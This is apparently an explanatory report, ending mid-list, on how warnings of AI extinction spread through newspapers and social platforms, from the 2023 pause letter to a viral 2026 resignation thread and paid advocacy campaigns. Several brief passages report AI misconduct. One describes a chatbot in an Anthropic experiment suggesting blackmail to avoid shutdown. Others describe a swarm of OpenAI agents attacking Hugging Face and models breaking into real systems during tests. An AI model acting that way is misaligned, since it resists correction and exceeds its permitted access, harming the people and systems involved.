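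Struckman and Kupiec's study was small, written for a course, and not peer reviewed. Roughly three-quarters of the people they emailed did not contribute, and the signatories who did may have been those with the most to explain. The interviews also took place in late April and early May, after weeks of public criticism, when a professor might have wanted to distance himself from the wilder passages of the text. So we can't use the study to estimate what proportion of all the signatories feared extinction. But it does show that a signature was poor evidence of agreement with the text, and that some journalists and readers were counting people as believers who were not.

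### From Hinton to Bletchley

In May, the warning came from Geoffrey Hinton, who was much harder to dismiss than earlier messengers. The New York Times reported on May 1 that he had left Google. He had not signed the pause letter, and no campaign group was speaking for him. Reporters could introduce him as the "Godfather of AI", who had helped invent the technology and had just given up his job. The press soon attached the nickname to the most extreme version of his message. One headline that Columbia Journalism Review collected as an example of ChatGPT-era coverage begins "'Godfather of AI' says AI could kill humans".

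Altman was next. On 16 May he told a United States Senate committee that AI could do "significant harm to the world" and asked for regulation. Newspapers reported his testimony to the wider public, and the Telegraph called him the "chatbot boss" in its headline.

Two weeks later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published the 22-word Statement on AI Risk. Its single sentence declares that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, had suggested using one sentence so that more people could agree to it. Hinton and Bengio signed, along with more than 100 professors of AI and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

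Unlike the pause letter, which gave many reasons for its demand but never mentioned extinction, the Statement named extinction and asked for no particular action. In a later newsletter, CAIS contrasted its aim of establishing a consensus about the risks with the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause. Altman, who had criticized the letter, could sign the Statement without slowing OpenAI down.

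The form of each document affected how reporters covered it. They had to summarise the letter, and they often chose its most famous signatory and its six-month deadline. They could quote the Statement nearly in full. The New York Times and the Washington Post both put the words "risk of extinction" in their headlines and attributed them to industry or technology leaders. The Post added that the risk was "on par with nukes", which went further than the signatories, who had listed nuclear war as another priority without giving or comparing probabilities.

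The Statement had no references or timetable, so there was little in it to dispute. Journalists turned instead to the signatories and asked why company heads would warn about their own products, and some suspected a marketing exercise. Because the Statement was only one sentence long, a signature on it is also better evidence of what the signatory believed than a signature on the letter, which Vardi could sign while disliking nearly every line. Even so, "risk" might mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand, and the signatories did not have to say which.

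The sentence was short enough for politicians to use. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, shared the Statement on Twitter and wrote that his government was looking at it "very carefully". When reporters asked Jean-Pierre about it, she replied that the government had to reduce AI's risks to seize its opportunities. Her reply isn't directly comparable to the laughter of two months before, because she was responding to hundreds of experts and executives rather than to one man's prediction that everyone would die.

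Sunak announced in June that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. In a speech the week before it opened, he read the Statement aloud, then told the public not to lose sleep over the risk. Officials from 28 countries, including the United States and China, met company heads and researchers at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Governments were now warning the public themselves, though in milder language than the campaigners had used. The declaration the officials signed acknowledged that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but did not mention extinction.

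### What readers saw

Famous headlines are a poor guide to ordinary coverage because people remember the ones that stood out. Roe and Perkins (2023) studied coverage more systematically in *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*. They searched a news database for British headlines from 1 January to 30 May 2023 that contained terms such as "ChatGPT", "AI" and "OpenAI", kept the 671 that were clearly about the technology, and read them to sort them into themes.

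The largest theme, which Roe and Perkins named "Impending Danger", accounted for 248 headlines, or 37 per cent. Another 26 per cent explained the technology or announced a new feature. Headlines about AI's benefits made up 13 per cent, and those about its errors or misuse 11 per cent. The rest were jokes, reporters' experiments with chatbots, or hard to classify. The share of danger headlines ranged from 29 per cent at the Daily Mail to 50 per cent at the Daily Star, but Roe and Perkins found few significant differences between left-leaning and right-leaning newspapers.

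The 37 per cent includes headlines about job losses as well as extinction. Roe and Perkins's examples for the category include the Daily Mail's "Rise of the bots! AI to put quarter of jobs at risk" and an Independent headline reporting that Musk was launching a rival chatbot after warning of "annihilation". They do not say how many headlines there were of each kind, so the figure does not show what share were about extinction. They also read only headlines, which editors write to attract attention, so the articles themselves may have been calmer.

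The monthly totals are more useful for working out what drove the coverage.

| Month in 2023 | UK headlines | Main events |
|---|---|---|
| January | 38 | Microsoft announces a new investment in OpenAI |
| February | 133 | Google announces its chatbot Bard; Bing's "Sydney"; Yudkowsky on Bankless |
| March | 127 | GPT-4; the pause letter and Yudkowsky's TIME article in the last three days |
| April | 178 | Debate over the letter; Italy blocks ChatGPT; Musk announces his rival chatbot |
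| May (to the 30th) | 195 | Hinton leaves Google; Altman at the Senate; the Statement on the last day |

Headlines increased about fivefold between January and May. (Roe and Perkins also call it a threefold rise in their conclusion, which does not match their table.) By far the biggest jump, from 38 to 133, came in February, when the technology companies were announcing products and before the Future of Life Institute published its letter. The letter may have contributed to the rise from March to April, but the Italian ban and the continuing excitement over GPT-4 would also have produced headlines. The Statement can hardly have affected these figures, because Roe and Perkins stopped collecting headlines on the day it appeared.

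Ryazanov and colleagues had a larger sample and could compare coverage before and after ChatGPT's release. They collected 5,846 articles mentioning AI, published between six months before the release and six months after it, from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites (eight American, five British and five Indian). The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, a little over sixfold, though their abstract calls the rise tenfold. Even sixfold may be somewhat too high, because one of their search terms was "ChatGPT", which could have found almost nothing from before the release, and because, as they acknowledge, Google may favour recent pages.

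To see how the content changed, they used a program that recognises types of situation, such as a warning, from the words in a sentence. The share of articles with at least one expression related to danger rose from 38 to 45 per cent. In sentences about AI, warnings became three times as common relative to everything else. Because coverage also grew, the number of warnings rose from 37 in the first six months to 845 in the second.

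Not all of these were warnings about extinction. Ryazanov and colleagues cite a headline about artists warning against AI-generated images. Words to do with catastrophe and killing took up about the same share of the text before and after ChatGPT's release, with no statistically significant change. Two of the researchers read 400 of the danger-related sentences and found that the proportion presenting AI as the source of the danger had roughly doubled, to about two-thirds. Much of that increase came from specific abuses such as fraud and cheating in exams. Vague threats from AI also doubled, to nearly 30 per cent of the sentences, and this category would tend to include talk of doom without details.

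Extinction arguments usually involve something like artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common name for AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people can. Articles that mentioned AGI made up about 1.9 per cent of the AI articles they studied both before and after ChatGPT, but the number of such articles rose from 15 to 100. Someone who read the news in general was therefore nearly seven times as likely as before to come across the idea, while someone who read only AI news was no more likely to. This is a rough indicator, because an article can discuss extinction without mentioning AGI, but it suggests that coverage of the specialists' subject grew largely because AI coverage as a whole was growing.

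Fear was more prominent in some parts of the press. Pedersen examined 55 articles from Canada's Globe and Mail and from The Economist that mentioned ChatGPT and touched on education. Nineteen, including 17 from the Globe and Mail, contained a theme she calls "Vulnerability, Fear, and Existential Risk", while 27 emphasized how much the technology could do. Her category is broad enough to include a lecturer's anxiety about essays, so her count can't be compared directly with the results of the other two studies.

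### How much was ChatGPT and how much was advocacy?

The volume of coverage is the easiest part to explain, because it surged when companies released products, before the open letters appeared. It also rose about tenfold on the five Indian news sites, far from the American and British groups organising the warnings. Campaigners had tried for years to interest the press in AI without producing a comparable surge. Even if they had all kept quiet in 2023, the press would almost certainly still have published a great many articles about chatbots.

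Advocates had more influence over what some of those articles were about. Newspapers debated a six-month pause because the Future of Life Institute had proposed one. The phrase "risk of extinction" appeared in headlines on 30 May because CAIS had put it in a one-sentence statement and persuaded company heads to sign. Struckman and Kupiec go further and call the pause letter an inflection point that helped make AI's risks almost as mainstream as AI itself. Several of their interviewees agreed, but all had signed the letter, and nobody had measured its effect.

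The Future of Life Institute's 2015 letter, which Musk, Russell and Bart Selman also signed, is a rough comparison. It made headlines for a few days and then faded. By 2023 millions of people had used chatbots, which probably made a large difference. But the 2015 letter also made no demand beyond a mild request for more research, which would have struggled to make the front page in any year. No society has had ChatGPT without also having people who warn about it, so there is no comparison for ChatGPT without the warnings.

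A researcher could narrow the uncertainty by counting the articles that mention human extinction each week and checking whether the number rose with each product release or with each appeal. Neither of the two larger studies allows this, because Ryazanov and colleagues compare two six-month blocks, and Roe and Perkins break down their themes by newspaper but not by month.

Even with weekly counts, some of the credit could not be divided between ChatGPT and the specialists who were already worried. The institute defined its pause by reference to GPT-4, so there would have been no such letter without the product. Hinton belonged to no campaign, and he said the recent performance of chatbots had changed his mind about how soon AI might overtake people. TIME's February cover story responded to the companies' race, but its reporters also noted that only about 80 to 120 people in the world worked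 full-time on alignment, which they could report only because a field of worried specialists already existed.

The earlier warnings helped lead to ChatGPT. Musk and Altman helped found OpenAI in 2015 partly because they feared what others might do with advanced AI. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had got many people in the industry interested in AGI and had played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

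## How do social platforms spread an extinction warning?

In 2023, newspaper editors and television producers strongly influenced how many people heard the warning. On X (formerly Twitter), a post's reach depends largely on software that predicts which posts each user will react to. This software can bring an enormous audience to someone who had none. Jacob Coxon had almost no online presence before September 2026, according to *Τζέικομπ Κόξον*, a Greek profile of him by Newsit. A day after he posted his resignation thread, it had more than 90 million views.

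### How a post spreads

A warning that goes viral tends to pass through these steps:

1. The platform shows the post to a first audience, mainly the author's followers and a few other people it expects to be interested.
2. Some of them react by liking the post, replying, reposting it or stopping to read.
3. The ranking system treats those reactions as a sign of how other users would behave, and shows the post to more of the people it expects to engage with it.
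4. People with large followings repost it, some to agree and some to ridicule it.
5. Reporters notice the numbers, write about the post and interview its author.
6. The coverage comes back to the platform as links and video clips, which start the process again.

A post can stall at any step, and most never get past the second.

Twitter published part of its ranking code in spring 2023, which gave outsiders a look at the third step. For each user and each post, the program estimated the chance of a like, a repost, a reply and several other reactions. It multiplied each chance by a weight and added up the results. A predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like. X has changed its system since then, so we can't use those weights to work out how it treated any post in 2026. But they illustrate how disagreement can help a post spread, since angry replies also count as replies.

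Opponents also help spread an extinction warning, because criticizing it brings the subject to their own followers. Lincoln Square's *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* recounts that the political scientist Ian Bremmer answered Coxon's thread by questioning his expertise. Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said that asking Coxon about extinction was like asking an air-conditioning technician about climate change.

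Rebuttals also travel between platforms. In *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, the journalist Kat Tenbarge (2026), who regards extinction warnings as a way for AI companies to build hype, describes reposting a sceptical thread from Bluesky, a rival of X, on her Instagram account. She got a flood of messages, many from anxious people. Some had presumably heard of Coxon already, but others may have first heard of him through her rebuttal.

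### The arithmetic of a cascade

A simple formula shows how much onward sharing adds. Suppose the first audience gives a post N views, and each view leads on average to R further views, either because some viewers repost it or because their reactions prompt the ranking system to show it to others. The first N views lead to N × R more, those lead to N × R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, each round is smaller than the one before, and the total is

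N + NR + NR² + NR³ + … = N / (1 − R)

Suppose a post gets 10,000 initial views and each view leads to an average of R more. If R is 0.5, the following rounds bring 5,000 views, then 2,500, then 1,250, and the total approaches 20,000. If R is 0.9, they bring 9,000, then 8,100, then 7,290, and the total approaches 100,000. R is less than twice as high in the second case, but the post gets nine times as many onward views, 90,000 instead of 10,000. If R were 0.99, the total would approach a million.

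The formula fails once R reaches 1, because the rounds stop shrinking. No post can keep R that high for long, because eventually people lose interest or too few are left who haven't seen it.

Press coverage adds to N. If a television interview sends a million new viewers to the post, the cascade multiplies them too, so at an R of 0.5 the post gains two million viewers in total.

The formula's main weakness is that R is an average. A post gets the same number of views whether a thousand people each pass it to one friend or one celebrity shows it to a thousand followers, though it spreads very differently in each case.

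### Person to person, or from a few large accounts?

Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, devised a measure of how much an item spread from person to person, like an infection, rather than from a single source, like a broadcast. They drew a tree of who got each item from whom and averaged the number of steps between every pair of people in it. If 100 people repost a message directly from its author, the average is just under 2. If they pass it along a single chain, the average is 34.

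They applied the measure to about a billion shared items on Twitter, including news stories, videos, pictures and petitions. Popular items had spread in both ways and in almost every mixture of the two. But the measure was usually low, even for the most popular items, and an item's popularity depended largely on the size of its biggest single broadcast. "Going viral" is therefore often misleading. A campaigner would probably spread a warning further by winning over one person with a million followers than a thousand people with a hundred each.

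Goel and colleagues used data from the early 2010s, before Twitter ranked its main feed by predicted engagement. Large broadcasts are probably still important, but they no longer always come from a person, because the ranking system also shows posts to people who follow neither the author nor anyone who shared them.

### What engagement ranking favours

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared posts from the top of Twitter's ranked feed with the latest posts from accounts the user followed. They collected both sets for about 800 users in February 2023, and the users rated them. Of the political posts that the ranking system chose, 62 per cent expressed anger and 46 per cent expressed hostility towards the other political side. Among political posts in time order, the figures were 52 and 38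 per cent. Users did not prefer the political posts that the system picked for them.

The ranking system somewhat increased the amount of angry content in a feed that already had a lot of it. A difference of eight or ten percentage points is notable, but it would not by itself make an obscure post famous.

Wording has a smaller effect on each reader, but researchers have measured it more precisely. In *Negativity Drives Online News Consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 22,000 experiments by Upworthy, a website that tested several headlines for the same story on randomly chosen readers. Each extra negative word in a headline of average length raised the number of clicks by about 2.3 per cent. Words associated with sadness also increased clicks, while words associated with fear slightly reduced them.

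Upworthy readers' response to fear fits poorly with a popular explanation of why extinction warnings spread. In the post *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) writes that "fear sells" and that people cannot look away from it. He may still be right about the case he discusses, Coxon's resignation.

None of these researchers tested claims about human extinction, and findings about anger at a political party or clicks on headlines may not apply to dread of AI or to reposting a warning to friends. Coxon's opening post also accused two named companies of acting irresponsibly. If engagement ranking favoured the post, the accusation may have contributed as much as the warning of danger.

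### What the pause letter did on Twitter

In *Visualizing the Evolution of Twitter (X.com) Conversations*, Jess and Bayhan (2024) directly tracked an AI warning, the pause letter, on Twitter. They collected tweets from 15 March to 12 April 2023, about two weeks on either side of 28 March, when they say the main media took up the letter. The first newspaper reports appeared a day later.

The researchers wanted people who knew something about the technology, so they searched for combinations of terms such as "ChatGPT generative" and "OpenAI LLM" (LLM stands for large language model). They then linked accounts that had replied to, mentioned or retweeted one another. Their network diagrams show 1,323 accounts, each with at least ten connections.

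Jess and Bayhan first measured emotional tone with two programs that scored each tweet from −1 (most negative) to 1 (most positive). With the program they trusted more, the daily average stayed between 0.02 and 0.18, which is slightly positive, and the letter made almost no difference to it. They also counted tweets containing "risk", "danger" or "harm". The count jumped on 28 March and returned to roughly its earlier level the next day. Much of the jump came from retweets of a few influential accounts.

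Goel and colleagues' work would lead one to expect a brief spike like this, produced by a few accounts. But Jess and Bayhan are inconsistent about its cause. Later in their paper, they describe the same words as dispersed across the network and take this as a hint of a broader change in language rather than the effect of a few popular tweets. The speed of the decline counts against this later interpretation.

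The letter may have changed people's opinions even though the tone scores stayed flat. A calm sentence predicting the end of humanity could easily score as neutral. The two programs also scored some tweets very differently. One complaint about Italy's ban on ChatGPT scored −0.68 on the first and 0.05 on the second.

The searches also missed anyone who discussed the letter without using one of the technical phrases. Jess and Bayhan excluded quote tweets, in which users repost something with their own comment, even though opponents often spread warnings this way. "Risk" and "harm" could refer to fraud or bias as easily as to extinction. Jess and Bayhan had hoped to study a longer period, but they had only a month of data because Twitter ended free access for academics.

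The study is therefore better evidence about attention than about belief. Newspapers kept debating the pause through April, but these users' use of words about danger faded overnight.

### Coxon's thread

Coxon posted seven messages just after 5 p.m. San Francisco time on 8 September 2026. He had written them in advance and revised them several times with a friend. The Austrian newspaper article *Jetzt kennt ihn jeder*, in Kleine Zeitung, reports that he asked about ten people to share the thread and hoped it would go "a bit viral".

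People already worried about AI were the first to spread the thread widely. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI in 2024 over similar concerns, reposted it to about 50,000 followers within ten minutes. *I Agree With Jacob*, a post by the developer who blogs as paddo (2026), adds that three AI policy accounts quoted the thread within 15 minutes, and that the Wall Street Journal had published an exclusive story quoting Coxon 18 minutes before he posted. This timing later fed allegations of a coordinated campaign.

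Evan Hubinger of Anthropic then posted his agreement, with his estimate of more than 10 per cent. The L.A. Times' *Will ‘Coxon Day’ save us from AI destruction?* (2026) includes his reply among those that arrived "within minutes", but the timestamps on the two posts are 83 minutes apart. Hubinger quoted the third message in the thread, which contains the words "kill us all", so everyone who saw his post was also shown the extinction claim.

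People with large and very different audiences joined in. Ekonomist's Turkish report *Yapay zeka devinden istifa etti, uyardı* lists the investor Bill Ackman, the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang, the writer Alex Berenson and the left-wing commentator Krystal Ball. The press was nearly as quick. The technology site The Next Web published Stanciuc's (2026) *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* about seven and a half hours after the first message.

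Coxon then gave television interviews to CNN, CBS and Fox News, according to Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate*, and the celebrity news site TMZ asked the actor Matt Damon about human extinction. The Wall Street Journal reported, in an article republished by the Hindustan Times, that Patrece Lucas, a mental health counsellor in Detroit, saw Coxon on CNN, texted the clip to her group chats and posted it on LinkedIn. A few friends agreed with her, but she said others "think I'm the weird friend".

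Views of the first message rose very quickly for two days and then almost stopped. The message had more than 90 million views after 24 hours. About a day later, on the evening of 10 September, it had 158 million, according to *AI could kill all humans!* (Stewartson, 2026), a hostile commentary on the affair. *What will actually cause AI to ‘kill all humans’* (Geudens, 2026) reproduces the message with 167 million views on 12 September, and paddo gives 169 million for the following morning.

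A cascade looks like this once R has dropped well below 1, but the story itself was still growing. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower progress in AI, and other company heads endorsed it. Coxon's message gained little from this, presumably because people were now hearing about the subject from other posts and the news.

Some of the evidence comes from outside X. Views of Wikipedia's article on existential risk from AI rose more than tenfold, a record for the page, the Hindustan Times reported. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, said his publisher had told him the book sold more copies on the Wednesday than it usually sells in a week. The late-night host Jimmy Kimmel asked on air why people were not taking the danger more seriously. In Miami, members of a church Bible study group asked their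 minister about AI.

The Wikipedia figure is the most informative of these because people have to look for an article, whereas a post simply appears on their screens. But the Journal did not give the number of visits, and a tenfold rise from a low base can still mean few visits.

### How many people is 170 million views?

Far fewer than 170 million people saw Coxon's message on X, because X counts displays, not people. A user who scrolled past the message, saw it again when a friend reposted it and then opened it from a news article could account for three views. Kleine Zeitung nevertheless reported that 171 million people had read the message.

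Reactions give a firm but very low minimum for how many people read the message. When it had 167 million views, it also had 783,000 likes, 162,000 reposts and 19,600 replies, which together equal about 0.6 per cent of the views. An account can like a post only once, so at least 783,000 accounts saw the message and responded, less any that were run by software or have since been deleted. Most people who read a post don't visibly react, so the true readership must be well above 783,000, but the range between that figure and 167 million is wide.

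Adding up views across posts makes the overcount worse. The Wall Street Journal wrote of "hundreds of millions of views" for Coxon and a colleague. Hubinger's post had 37 million views on 10 September, which brings the total for the two posts to roughly 200 million, but many people must have seen both.

The famous total also covers only the first message in Coxon's thread, which does not mention extinction. It says that the companies are "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence. The claim that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade" comes two messages later. A user who read only the first message might have thought Coxon was talking about jobs, hacking or war. The 37 million count for Hubinger's post is a better guide to how often X displayed the extinction claim, though it leaves out everyone who read further down Coxon's thread.

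View counts can also understate how many people a warning reaches. Lucas's friends, Kimmel's audience and the Bible study group in Miami could all have heard the warning without opening X. The thread's view count is almost no help in estimating how many people heard about it that way.

### Why this thread and not the earlier ones?

Other people had left AI companies with similar warnings and drawn far less attention, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in the Fortune article *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Jan Leike, who had led alignment work at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024 with a post that got 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, and his announcement got about a million views.

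Coxon's position as an insider gave him credibility. He quit two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, which cites an Axios interview. That made it harder to accuse him of talking up his employer's value, although he still owned shares in OpenAI. But Leike and Sharma were also insiders, and both had worked on safety, while Coxon had spent nearly all his time on pretraining, the stage when a model acquires its basic abilities. Being an insider may have been necessary for a response on this scale, but it can't explain why Coxon's post got about 28 times as many views as Leike's.

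Leike's and Coxon's posts differ in wording, although Lichtenberg calls them nearly identical. Leike criticized how OpenAI was run, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Coxon said that the people building AI thought it might kill everybody within a few years, a claim that readers can react to without any interest in OpenAI's management.

paddo attributes the reach mainly to what happened next, when serving employees confirmed what Coxon had said. Hubinger's post turned one man's claim about his colleagues' private fears into something close to an admission. This is plausible, and it fits the attention that Hubinger's own post received. It is also hard to separate cause from effect, because colleagues have more reason to comment on a thread that is already spreading. To test the idea, somebody would need to know how fast the thread was growing before and after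 Hubinger's post, and only X has those figures.

An earlier case suggests that insiders' agreement alone was not enough. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, signed an open letter asking the American government to support ways of deliberately slowing AI development. The letter made far less of an impression, but it was also about policy and did not estimate anyone's chance of dying.

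Many commentators explain the attention to Coxon's warning by pointing to the summer's news, especially the July attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of more than a thousand OpenAI agents. Coxon calls the attack a "warning shot" in his sixth message. Lambert compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, which he thinks had dried by September because of the attack and a celebrated AI result on the Navier–Stokes equations, a famous problem in mathematics. This would help explain why Sharma's warning in February, before the attack, went largely unnoticed. The attack also gave Coxon's readers an example of AI systems doing what their makers had not wanted, which Hawking and Musk could not offer in 2014. But the employees' letter also came after the attack, so the attack cannot be the whole explanation either.

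The timing suited the story. Kokotajlo's interview with Joe Rogan, one of the world's most popular podcasters, came out on the same day as the thread. According to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*, Anthropic disclosed that week that its models had broken into real systems during a test for the fourth time. Reporters already writing about AI out of control now had a striking quotation from a young man who was willing to go on television.

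X's ranking system almost certainly helped spread the thread, since an account with so few followers could not otherwise have reached this many people, though how much it helped is unknown. Kleine Zeitung describes the thread's wording as perfectly prepared for X's algorithm, but its only evidence is the thread's reach. The same system had also shown people Sharma's announcement seven months earlier.

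Luck also matters, though explanations after the event tend to leave it out. When R is close to 1, a slight change in it greatly changes the total number of views. Suppose that Leike's and Coxon's posts had each started with about 3 million views. An R of 0.5 would have taken Leike's to 6 million, and an R of 0.982 would have taken Coxon's to nearly 170 million. Coxon's post could therefore have drawn about 28 times as many views without being 28 times as frightening or credible. Each view only had to lead to about twice as many further views, and several modest advantages together could have caused that.

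Popularity can also depend on what the first few people happen to do. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, let thousands of people download unknown songs in eight separate online groups, where they could see what others in their group had chosen. The best songs seldom did badly and the worst seldom did well, but many others were hits in one group and failures in another. If 8 September were repeated, Coxon's thread might reach 20 million views, or 2 million. The blogger Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, lists several possible causes and concedes that he doesn't know which was responsible, which is reasonable given only one case.

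A second case came in February 2026, when Matt Shumer, the head of a small AI company, posted an essay on X called "Something Big Is Happening". He warned that AI would soon take over most work that people do on a screen, and advised readers to get their finances in order. Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning?* reported 33 million views early on, and Stewartson puts the eventual total at well over 100 million.

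Shumer did not work at a leading laboratory, had not given anything up and, as his critics pointed out, had AI products to sell. His essay appeared five months before the Hugging Face attack. An alarming post about AI could therefore reach an audience this large without a resignation, a colleague's confession or a swarm of rogue agents. Here too, opponents helped spread the essay. One called it "AI-generated word salad", and the Washington Post columnist Megan McArdle replied that if word salad could convince so many people, AI must be more disruptive than they thought.

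But Shumer was writing about jobs, a danger that readers could relate to their own lives. The spread of his essay shows that X's users were willing to share bad news about AI by early 2026. Sharma posted his warning that "the world is in peril" on X the same month, and it got about a million views.

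## Is the attention spontaneous, paid for or good for business?

Critics say that advocacy groups buy the attention AI extinction warnings get, that campaigners stage viral moments such as Jacob Coxon's resignation, and that AI companies profit from the fear. A contract or budget can show that a group paid for a video, but proving staging would require evidence of who planned what before the event. Profiteering is the hardest to establish, because a company can gain from a warning that its staff sincerely believe. A critic would have to show that the warning brought in customers, investors or helpful laws.

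### Paying creators to talk about AI

Advocacy groups pay to reach viewers, some of them openly. All the videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British campaign group, drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), a Washington Post report reprinted in April. One paid collaboration with a YouTube creator drew 1.6 million views, and an episode ControlAI sponsored of the science show SciShow drew 1.8 million.

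ControlAI paid to reach an audience, but the creators it funded did not necessarily share its views. Hank Green, the YouTube star behind SciShow, told the Post that he takes a range of views about AI seriously but leans towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us".

Other groups train creators instead of sponsoring single videos. The Frame Fellowship ran for eight weeks in San Francisco from January to March 2026. A fellow's fundraising page on Manifund, a site for funding projects, lists ControlAI among the fellowship's partners. *The Frame Fellowship*, an advertisement for the programme, offered flights, housing, a stipend, meals and production resources, though the fellow on Manifund was still raising money for travel, accommodation and living costs. In return for the programme's support, fellows had to devote 60 per cent of their content during the eight weeks to AI's impact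 on society. Workplace automation counted as well as catastrophe, so a fellow could meet the quota without mentioning extinction.

One of Frame's founders reported the fellowship's results in *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, a post that also asked for donations. The organisers chose 11 fellows from more than 150 applicants, and the fellows made over 260 pieces of content with an estimated 7 million views, or about 27,000 each. The first message in Coxon's thread drew about 24 times the fellowship's total. Afterwards, 60 per cent of the fellows, six or seven people, received funding, contracts or partnerships from groups that included ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute. According to *Meet the fellows*, a second, ten-week round began on 7 September 2026, the day before Coxon posted.

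The Future of Life Institute also pays creators directly. Its *Digital Media Accelerator* invites applications from people who already have a following, especially those who would cover AI safety regularly. By April 2026 it had funded 30 projects, and it planned to spend $100,000 a month.

A pitch by Mox, one of the organisations that presented Frame, for a similar three-month fellowship suggests what that money might buy. Mox estimated that AI safety videos get about 120 minutes of viewing per dollar and called this "attention arbitrage", meaning that attention was cheap for what it was worth. At that rate, $100,000 would buy 200,000 hours of viewing a month. This is a fundraiser's estimate, and it measures viewing time, not whether anybody understood or believed the video.

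The conditions were looser at Plz Don't Kill Us, a month-long boot camp in Berkeley in July 2026. Transformer's *Plz Don’t Kill Us* describes nearly 60 creators living there rent-free, with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded, covering part of the cost. Each creator had to post a video at least 15 seconds long every day or leave the house. The videos could be about anything, as long as they were not "neglectfully misinformed" or needlessly cruel.

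The largest campaign began after Coxon's thread, on 3 October 2026, when a group of creators called Team Human started asking their followers to sign a call for a global slowdown in AI development. *AISN #83*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), counts more than 60 well-known creators, including the science channel Kurzgesagt and the engineer Mark Rober. The CAIS press release credits the coalition with over 300 million combined subscribers, a total that counts people more than once if they follow several of the channels. CAIS, the group behind the Statement on AI Risk, supported the launch, which could mean that it provided publicity, staff or payment. It was more specific about a songwriting contest on life with AI, which offered $25,000 in prizes.

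Technology donors help fund the Tarbell Center, which trains reporters, helps pay for them to cover AI in established newsrooms, and publishes Transformer. In the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, the center's director says that fellows and newsrooms have complete autonomy, and the Examiner acknowledges that some fellows have written about AI's benefits. But paying for more AI reporters will probably lead to more stories about AI, even if donors have no influence over the content.

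### Payments on the other side

Supporters of the industry also pay influencers. Build American AI is the non-profit arm of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a US political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums). Leading the Future's funders include Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. In 2026 WIRED reported that Build American AI had paid for a social media campaign in two stages. According to IBTimes UK's summary of the report, *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, lifestyle influencers first praised American AI in posts about family routines and productivity, and then marketing agencies looked for creators to warn about China.

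The Russian news site The Insider reports in *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ* that the agencies offered $5,000 for a TikTok video. In a sample script, the speaker has just learned that China is trying hard to overtake the United States in AI, and she worries about her children's data and American jobs. WIRED got its information from an employee of one agency and from several creators who had received offers. Some creators refused.

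OpenAI told WIRED that it had no corporate ties to either group and had given them no money. *ICYMI* (2026), from The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group critical of large technology companies, nevertheless lists OpenAI among the network's backers. Both sides can claim to be right because Brockman, the company's president, donated his own money. The distinction matters legally, but it matters much less to a viewer who wants to know whether people with a stake in AI paid for the video.

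A viewer may not be able to find out whether a video was paid for. One creator with 1.4 million Instagram followers marked her post of 1 April as an advertisement without saying who had paid for it. The Insider later found that a line naming Build American AI had been added to the post. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission expects people who are paid to promote a product to say so clearly, but it wrote its guidance for commercial advertising, and it is less clear whether that guidance covers a video for a political cause. Fellowships are even harder to label, because a creator may keep talking about AI for years after a campaign group supported her, and none of those later videos is a sponsored post.

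Both sides therefore buy reach, though nobody has worked out what share of the attention to AI risk they paid for. Money is also only one way to get an audience. Drew Spartz, who runs the AI safety channel Species, told the fellows in Berkeley about a video on an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped at first, but after he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail deep in the research paper, it got 10 million views.

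### Was Coxon's resignation a coordinated campaign?

Allies of the Trump administration and the technology industry say that a network of AI safety groups helped Coxon stage his exit to win favourable regulation. David Sacks, who had been Trump's AI and crypto adviser, made the case on the All-In podcast. The argument, as it appears in Ciel Voilé's *Coxon, lanceur d'alerte de l'IA ?* (2026), a French transcript, runs roughly as follows:

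1. Coxon's account had almost no followers or earlier posts, yet it reached an immense audience within a day.
2. Three professional advocates spread the thread in its first 15 minutes: Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project.
3. All three groups receive money from Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee who also led an early investment in Anthropic.
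4. The Wall Street Journal published its story minutes before the thread appeared, so somebody had briefed the newspaper in advance.

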